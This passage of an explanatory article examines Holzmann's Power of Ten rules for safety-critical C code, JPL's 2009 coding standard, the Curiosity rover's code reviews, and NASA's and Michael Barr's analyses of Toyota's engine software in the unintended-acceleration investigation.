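Rule 5 also forbids any assertion that a tool can prove will never fail. Holzmann explains in the manuscript version that programmers should not be able to meet the quota by adding `assert(true)`, but the ban also covers useful assertions. Suppose a function calculates an index as the remainder after dividing by 8, and asserts that the index is less than 8 before using it in an eight-entry table. A tool can prove this, so the rule forbids the assertion. If a colleague later changes the divisor to 16 and forgets to enlarge the table, no assertion will catch the error. A better analyser can prove more assertions, so more of them break the rule, even though proving assertions is the aim of program verification.

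JPL kept the ban and yet recommends static assertions, which the compiler evaluates and which are therefore always provable. One of its examples checks that memory addresses are 32 bits long:

```c
c_assert( 1 / (sizeof(void *) & 4) );
```

With 64-bit addresses, the divisor is zero and the compiler gives a warning. The trick needs care, because with 32-bit addresses the expression is 1/4, which C truncates to 0, so the testing version of the macro would also report a failure at run time. C has had `_Static_assert` for this purpose since 2011. A sensible way to apply the ban is to leave provable assertions out of the count but keep them in the code, as static assertions where possible and as comments otherwise.

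### Short functions and small scopes

To follow rule 4, a programmer splits a long function into parts that each do one job. Splitting it in the wrong place often leads to long parameter lists, because the parts still need each other's data. JPL also limits each function to six parameters.

The Otago critic points out that programmers now read code on screens, so the size of a sheet of paper no longer matters, and argues that the rule should limit how much a programmer must take in at once. A 70-line list of simple cases can be easier to follow than three 25-line functions that make sense only together. This is right, but a tool can't measure understanding the way it counts lines. JPL concedes that mechanical checks can't easily capture clarity. It made the 60-line limit a "should", so a team can keep the 70-line list if it gives a reason.

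To follow rule 6, a programmer declares a working variable inside the block that uses it, and marks a variable that only one file needs as `static`, which hides it from other files. An analyser can flag a variable declared more widely than necessary. JPL also forbids giving an inner variable the same name as an outer one, and the compiler option `-Wshadow` reports such duplicates.

Global variables shared between files can also corrupt memory if their declarations don't match. If one file defines `x` as a four-byte `int` and another declares it as an eight-byte `double`, a write from the second file overwrites the memory next to `x`. JPL warned in 2009 that most compilers and analysers missed this. The remedy is to put the shared declaration in one header file and include that header in both files.

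The critic calls rule 6 excellent advice and asks only why it is limited to data, since programmers should keep functions and types local too. C programmers can do this for helper functions by marking them `static`. Large buffers are harder to keep local in practice, because a 10,000-byte buffer moved into a function goes on the stack and raises worst-case stack use. Declaring the buffer `static` inside the function avoids this, but two tasks that call the function at the same time will overwrite each other's data.

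### Return values and parameters

Holzmann has doubts about rule 7, which he thinks may be the most often violated of the ten. Read strictly, it requires checking the return value of every `printf`. He therefore lets programmers write `(void)` before a call to show that they are deliberately ignoring its result, and asks for a comment in less obvious cases. An analyser can list the ignored results that have neither. SciTools' checker for Holzmann's rules checks for ignored return values and unchecked parameters separately.

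Fully checking every parameter can make a fast function slow. The Otago critic's example is C's `bsearch`, which finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range. In an array of a million items it needs about 20 comparisons, but confirming that the array is sorted takes nearly a million. JPL's revision lets either the caller or the called function do the checking, except in public functions, which several tasks use and which must check their own parameters. A library function like `bsearch` falls under this exception, so the revision doesn't help here. The practical solution is for the function to make only quick checks, such as that the array's address is not null, and for the code that builds the array to establish its order once.

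### The preprocessor

A programmer can meet most of rule 8 by using functions and constants instead of elaborate macros. Tools can flag the banned constructs. Holzmann wants them to flag every conditional compilation directive too, so that the programmer has to justify each one in the code. He reasons that ten such directives allow up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 versions of the program, each of which would need testing.

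Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations whether they are tested during compilation or at run time, as the critic says, but the two cases differ for a tool. The compiler and the analyser process all the branches of ordinary `if` statements in one program, but with conditional compilation they process only one version at a time. A version that nobody has built lately may not even compile.

The critic's objection about tracing is stronger. Rule 8 bans macros that take a variable number of arguments, which programmers can use to print only the debugging messages above a chosen level of detail. They can use logging functions with fixed arguments instead, though these are less convenient. Despite the critic's fear, teams could still define their own assertion macros under a ban on conditional compilation, by keeping one `c_assert` and linking in a different logging function for flight.

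### Levels of dereferencing

The expression `p->next->value` follows two pointers, so it breaks the 2006 version of rule 9, which allows one. A programmer can comply by taking one step at a time, which leaves room for a check:

```c
q = p->next;
if (!c_assert(q != NULL)) {
    return ERROR;
}
v = q->value;
```

JPL's 2009 standard sets the limit at two levels of pointer indirection, in both declarations and use, but words it as a "should". Holzmann's slides give the limit as "N", which suggests he regards the number as adjustable.

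The Otago critic objects that the rule undermines abstract data types, which let one module use another's data without knowing how it is stored. In the critic's example, a function receives the address of a "token" and stores a new token there. The function complies if the other module represents tokens as integers but not if it represents them as pointers, even though pointers are safer because the compiler rejects nonsense such as multiplying two tokens. JPL's version of the rule largely answers this objection. C allows pointers to a structure whose contents are hidden, so the function can declare its parameter as `struct hidden **ans`, which keeps the structure private with two levels of indirection and no pointer concealed in a `typedef`. The objection holds under the one-level limit, at least as the critic reads it.

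### Zero warnings

Rule 10 is the one rule the critic accepts outright. JPL's minimum for the GCC compiler is `-Wall` and `-pedantic` with the 1999 C standard. JPL also suggests eight more options, because `-Wall` doesn't turn on every warning. Violations show up in the build. Turning on all warnings from the first day matters because a team that does so late may face thousands at once.

The rule covers false warnings too, and rewriting correct code to remove them takes time and can introduce a fault. Holzmann answers that many developers have dismissed a warning as false and learned much later that it was valid, and that code that misleads an analyser should be rewritten anyway. How the programmer rewrites it matters. Suppose a function sets `v` only if a sensor is ready, and later checks again that the sensor is ready before using `v`. A compiler may warn that `v` might have no value. Setting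 `v` to 0 at the start removes the warning, but if someone later breaks the second check, the program will silently use the 0 as a reading. Moving the use of `v` into the first `if` removes both the warning and that risk.

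## Applying the rules at JPL, in a Toyota investigation and elsewhere

JPL's 2009 C standard sorts its rules into six levels of compliance, and each project decides which level its code must reach. Each level includes all the rules of the levels before it. Together, the first four levels include all the Power of Ten rules, some of them altered.

| Level | Subject | Rules added | Running total | Power of Ten rules |
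|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC-1 | Language compliance | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| LOC-2 | Predictable execution | 10 | 12 | 1, 2, 3 |
| LOC-3 | Defensive coding | 7 | 19 | 5, 6, 7 |
| LOC-4 | Code clarity | 12 | 31 | 4, 8, 9 |
| LOC-5 | Remaining MISRA C "shall" rules | 73 | 104 | none |
| LOC-6 | Remaining MISRA C "should" rules | 16 | 120 | none |

A project records its choice of compliance levels in its software management plan. It can set different levels for different parts of a program, which helps with code inherited from earlier missions, because that code needs more rewriting at each further level. For new code, JPL expected compliance through LOC-4 to have no measurable effect on schedule or cost, but the standard gives no figures to support this.

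LOC-4 is the target for all mission-critical code. JPL expects safety-critical software, including software for missions with astronauts aboard, to meet the two highest levels as well, which brings the total to 120 rules. It is odd that the most critical software ends up with a standard as long as the ones Holzmann had complained about, but teams can now adopt the rules in stages, starting with those that JPL ties most closely to past failures.

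Of the 31 rules through LOC-4, 22 are "shall" rules and nine are "should" rules. The "should" rules include the limits on function length and pointers that JPL took from rules 4 and 9. Even the head of a mission can't waive a "shall" rule on their own.

### Rules for programs with several tasks

The standard's main addition to the ten rules concerns tasks that run at the same time. JPL wants tasks to exchange messages instead of accessing each other's data. Where tasks do share data, one task should own each item, and only the owner should change it. Suppose a camera task stores a picture in memory and a radio task transmits it. The camera task passes ownership to the radio task in a message and may no longer write to that memory, so it can't overwrite the picture during transmission.

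Many programs protect shared data with locks, which make other tasks wait. JPL advises against locks because they can stop a program. If one task locks the camera and waits for the radio, while another locks the radio and waits for the camera, neither can continue. Where holding two locks at once is unavoidable, tasks must always take them in the same documented order, which prevents this deadlock. The function that takes a lock must also release it, so that a reviewer or a tool can check both steps in one place.

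JPL also bans using delays to coordinate tasks. A programmer might make one task wait 50 milliseconds because another normally finishes in 30. If the second task takes 60 under heavy load, the first reads data that isn't ready. According to the standard, such delays have endangered spacecraft.

These rules reduce the ways tasks can interfere, but they don't prove that a program is free of deadlock. For the Curiosity rover, whose software runs 120 tasks in parallel, JPL also used Holzmann's model checker, Spin. Engineers applied it to several critical components, including the code that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up. They found several weaknesses and removed them before launch.

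### What NASA requires of its projects

NASA as a whole does not follow the Power of Ten, although the title of a University of Otago page, *NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development*, suggests that it does. Under *SWE-061*, NASA's agency-wide requirement on coding standards, each project manager must select, define and adhere to a standard, but can choose which one. An earlier revision also required managers to verify compliance, but NASA later removed that part, moving away from the checking that Holzmann wanted.

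JPL doesn't impose the rules on all its projects either. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a JPL project must state which coding standard it uses, but may adapt the institutional one, choose another or write its own. Goddard Space Flight Center has a separate C standard, dated 2005. The handbook lists Holzmann's article only as a further resource, but its own minimal list for high-reliability software has a lot in common with rules 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The list includes simple control flow, bounded loops, no dynamic allocation after start-up, small scopes, and checks on inputs and return values.

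JPL intended to review its C standard at least once every five years. The handbook page, which cites a NASA directive from 2022, still refers to version 1.0 from March 2009. JPL may have reviewed the standard without issuing a new version, but the 2009 version does not cover later changes to C, such as the static assertions added to the language in 2011.

### Curiosity's code reviews

The most detailed record of the standard in use comes from the Curiosity rover, which had a few million lines of flight software. Communications of the ACM reported that the team checked every new build for compliance each night. Four analysers ran on the code: Coverity, CodeSonar, Semmle and Uno, which Holzmann had written at Bell Labs. Their warnings overlapped surprisingly little, which supports rule 10's advice to use more than one analyser.

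A tool called Scrub displayed the warnings next to comments from reviewers. The developer responsible for a module had to answer each item with "agree", "disagree" or "discuss", and the reviewers met only once per module, to settle what was left. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, the team dealt with about 10,000 comments from reviewers and 30,000 reports from tools, or roughly 275 items per review. About 84% of the items led to changes in the code. Developers disagreed with 12.3% of the items and were overruled at the final meeting in a third of those cases.

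The rates at which human comments and tool reports led to code changes differed by less than 2%. This is good evidence that the developers didn't regard the warnings as mostly noise, a common fear about static analysis. It is much weaker evidence that the code had close to 30,000 faults, since some of the changes probably just rewrote correct code to satisfy the zero-warnings rule.

The figures also can't show how much the coding rules contributed. The tools looked for many kinds of likely bugs as well as rule violations, and the published totals don't separate the two. JPL introduced the standard at about the same time as the new review process and an exam that every flight-software developer had to pass. It had no comparable mission that used the reviews and tools without the rules. Curiosity landed safely, but so had earlier rovers developed under different standards.

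Commercial tools still support the rules. The vendor's table for CodeSonar 8.0 links the tool's warnings to rules in the JPL standard. Perforce's *NASA Power of 10*, a datasheet for the analyser Klocwork, classes all ten of Holzmann's rules as enforceable by static analysis, but the 2024 version of Klocwork enforces only seven. A team that relies on one tool should therefore check which rules it leaves to human reviewers.

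### NASA's examination of Toyota's engine software

In 2010 NASA applied the rules to Toyota software whose developers had never agreed to follow them. Drivers had reported unintended acceleration, and Congress wanted to know whether electronics could be the cause. Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* describes a ten-month study by 30 NASA engineers for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The software team focused on the engine control software of the four-cylinder 2005 Camry because that model had a consistently high rate of reported incidents.

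NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* includes a specific check against the Power of Ten as well as the results of several general-purpose tools. The main findings for each rule, from about 257,000 lines of C without comments or header files, were these:

| Rule | What NASA found in the 2005 Camry software |
|---|---|
| 1. Simple control flow | Indirect recursion in three places |
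| 2. Bounded loops | 17 potentially unbounded loops according to Coverity, 59 in the Power of Ten check |
| 3. No allocation after start-up | No dynamic memory allocation at all |
| 4. Short functions | 200 functions longer than 75 lines, the longest 740 |
| 6. Small scope | 8,057 warnings about variables declared more widely than necessary |
| 7. Checked values | 209 warnings about return values, 1,253 about parameters |
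| 8. Limited preprocessor | 16 potentially recursive macros |
| 9. Restricted pointers | 18 pointer types hidden in `typedef` declarations |
| 10. Zero warnings | 142 from the GCC compiler in strict mode, 418 from Coverity |

The two figures for loops show how much a count of violations depends on the tool. NASA's limit on function length was also higher than Holzmann's 60 lines. More importantly, he published the rules in June 2006, after Toyota had written this software, so the table can't show that Toyota's engineers ignored them. Toyota's own standard, an 81-page document largely about naming and style, did not require loop bounds or limit the length of functions.

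NASA's judgement of the code was mixed. Coverity gave 0.74 warnings per thousand lines, counting comments and blank lines, and the team regarded a rate near or below one as a sign of a well-managed process. The team was more critical of the 9,273 global variables that any task could access. Someone would have to check each one for interference between tasks, which NASA estimated could take 17 to 34 weeks. Rule 6 and JPL's ownership rule are meant to reduce that work.

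Recursion caused the clearest practical problem. Toyota had used a static analysis tool to calculate that the software needed at most 1,688 bytes of stack, and had reserved 4,096. But according to its manual, the tool could not handle recursive calls, so 1,688 bytes was not a proven limit. Toyota's engineers said they had used recursion deliberately, to connect new code to an existing component without having to change and retest it, and that no path could recurse more than once. When NASA traced one of the three places where the code used recursion by hand, it found a path that recursed twice, which Toyota then confirmed. The other two places remained unanalysed.

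NASA had similar trouble with timing. It gave a sample of regularly scheduled functions to aiT, a tool that calculates worst-case running times, and the tool couldn't analyse any of them without help. One function contained a loop that waited for a timer, and another called assembly code with a loop whose limit Toyota's engineers had to supply. With the engineers' help, aiT could handle these loops, but it still couldn't analyse a function that had to run every millisecond, because that function contained recursion. For the functions aiT could analyse, the worst-case running time was always less than a tenth of the time between runs. All the code may therefore have been fast enough, but NASA couldn't prove it.

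NASA found no software cause of unintended acceleration. It inspected the compiler and analyser warnings, analysed timing and used model checking, but none of these revealed a cause. But the software study lasted only about four months, and NASA had no realistic simulation of the car to test the code against. Its attempt to verify how the software learned the accelerator pedal's resting position was inconclusive. Koopman (2014) points out that NASA also did not examine the software on the throttle system's second chip, which monitored the main processor.

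### The evidence for the plaintiffs

Michael Barr, an embedded-software expert, reached a different conclusion for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2007. His team had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months. In the slides for his testimony, Barr called the code defective and said that misbehaviour of the throttle system was a cause of unintended acceleration.

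Barr calculated that the software could fill 94% of its 4,096-byte stack, leaving about 250 bytes, before he had counted the recursion. Toyota had told NASA the figure was 41%. Barr attributed the difference to Toyota leaving out function calls made through pointers, about 350 library and assembly functions, and the stack space that the operating system uses when it switches tasks. Rule 9's ban on function pointers would have prevented the first omission, but no coding rule ensures that engineers include all the code in the calculation.

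An overflowing stack can overwrite other data, and Barr listed overflow among several possible sources of memory corruption. He argued that corruption could stop a task he called Task X, which calculated how far to open the throttle and contained most of the safety responses. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open at its last setting while the rest of the software kept running. In one vehicle test, the car accelerated for 30 seconds after a task had stopped, and no safety mechanism intervened.

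The test shows what could happen once a task has stopped, but not that a stack overflow or any other bug stopped one in the car that crashed. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, explaining that restarting the car erases the evidence. He inferred a software failure partly from the absence of mechanical faults and from an eyewitness account that the driver was braking.

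Toyota blamed driver error, according to Koopman, who testified for the plaintiffs. The jury found Toyota liable (Bagnara, 2021, *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*). Experts continued to disagree about the cause after the verdict. A 2016 critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine rejected the Task X theory on technical grounds. Its writer disclosed that several car manufacturers had hired his company after he reviewed the trial materials.

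The dispute over the stack bears most directly on the Power of Ten. If the code had followed rules 1 and 9, a tool with access to all of it could have calculated the worst-case stack usage, and Toyota, NASA and Barr could have checked each other's figures.

### Do violations predict faults?

Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C in the Camry software. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), in its account of Koopman's testimony, gives an industry rule of thumb that for every 30 violations there are, on average, three minor bugs and one major one. By that rule, the software would have about 8,000 minor bugs and 2,700 major ones, or roughly ten major bugs per thousand lines.

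That is hard to believe for software in cars that mostly worked. A more basic flaw in the rule of thumb is that it counts every violation equally. NASA checked the Camry code against 35 MISRA C rules and got 7,134 warnings, but three rules about macros produced almost 99% of them. One of these forbids `#undef`, which cancels a macro's definition. Code with 2,659 uses of `#undef` may be confusing to read, but it is much less alarming than a single recursive call whose depth nobody can bound.

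Even when a warning identifies a real mistake, the mistake may be harmless. Uno found that Toyota's code wrote 17 bytes into a 16-byte array. NASA confirmed the overflow and established that the extra byte did no harm when the program ran. The same mistake next to a more important variable could have been serious. The total number of violations is little guide to how serious they are, so engineers have to examine them individually.

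### Beyond C

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center drafted a standard with six mandatory practices meant to apply to every programming language. According to the NASA handbook, these practices overlapped strongly with the handbook's own minimal list. Marshall evidently thought much of the advice on bounded loops, memory, scope and checking would also apply to languages other than C.

The designers of hO, a specialised language used for an instrument on Europe's JUICE mission to Jupiter, consider only one of the ten rules still relevant in their language. This suggests that the others mostly make up for weaknesses in C. That argument has considerable merit, because a language without `goto`, function pointers or a preprocessor needs no rules against them, and its compiler enforces the restriction on everyone.

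The two views can both be right, because a new language can build in many of the restrictions that C programmers must impose on themselves. But most general-purpose languages allow recursion, unbounded loops and memory allocation at any time, so a team using one still needs something like rules 1 to 3 if it wants a tool to calculate the worst case.
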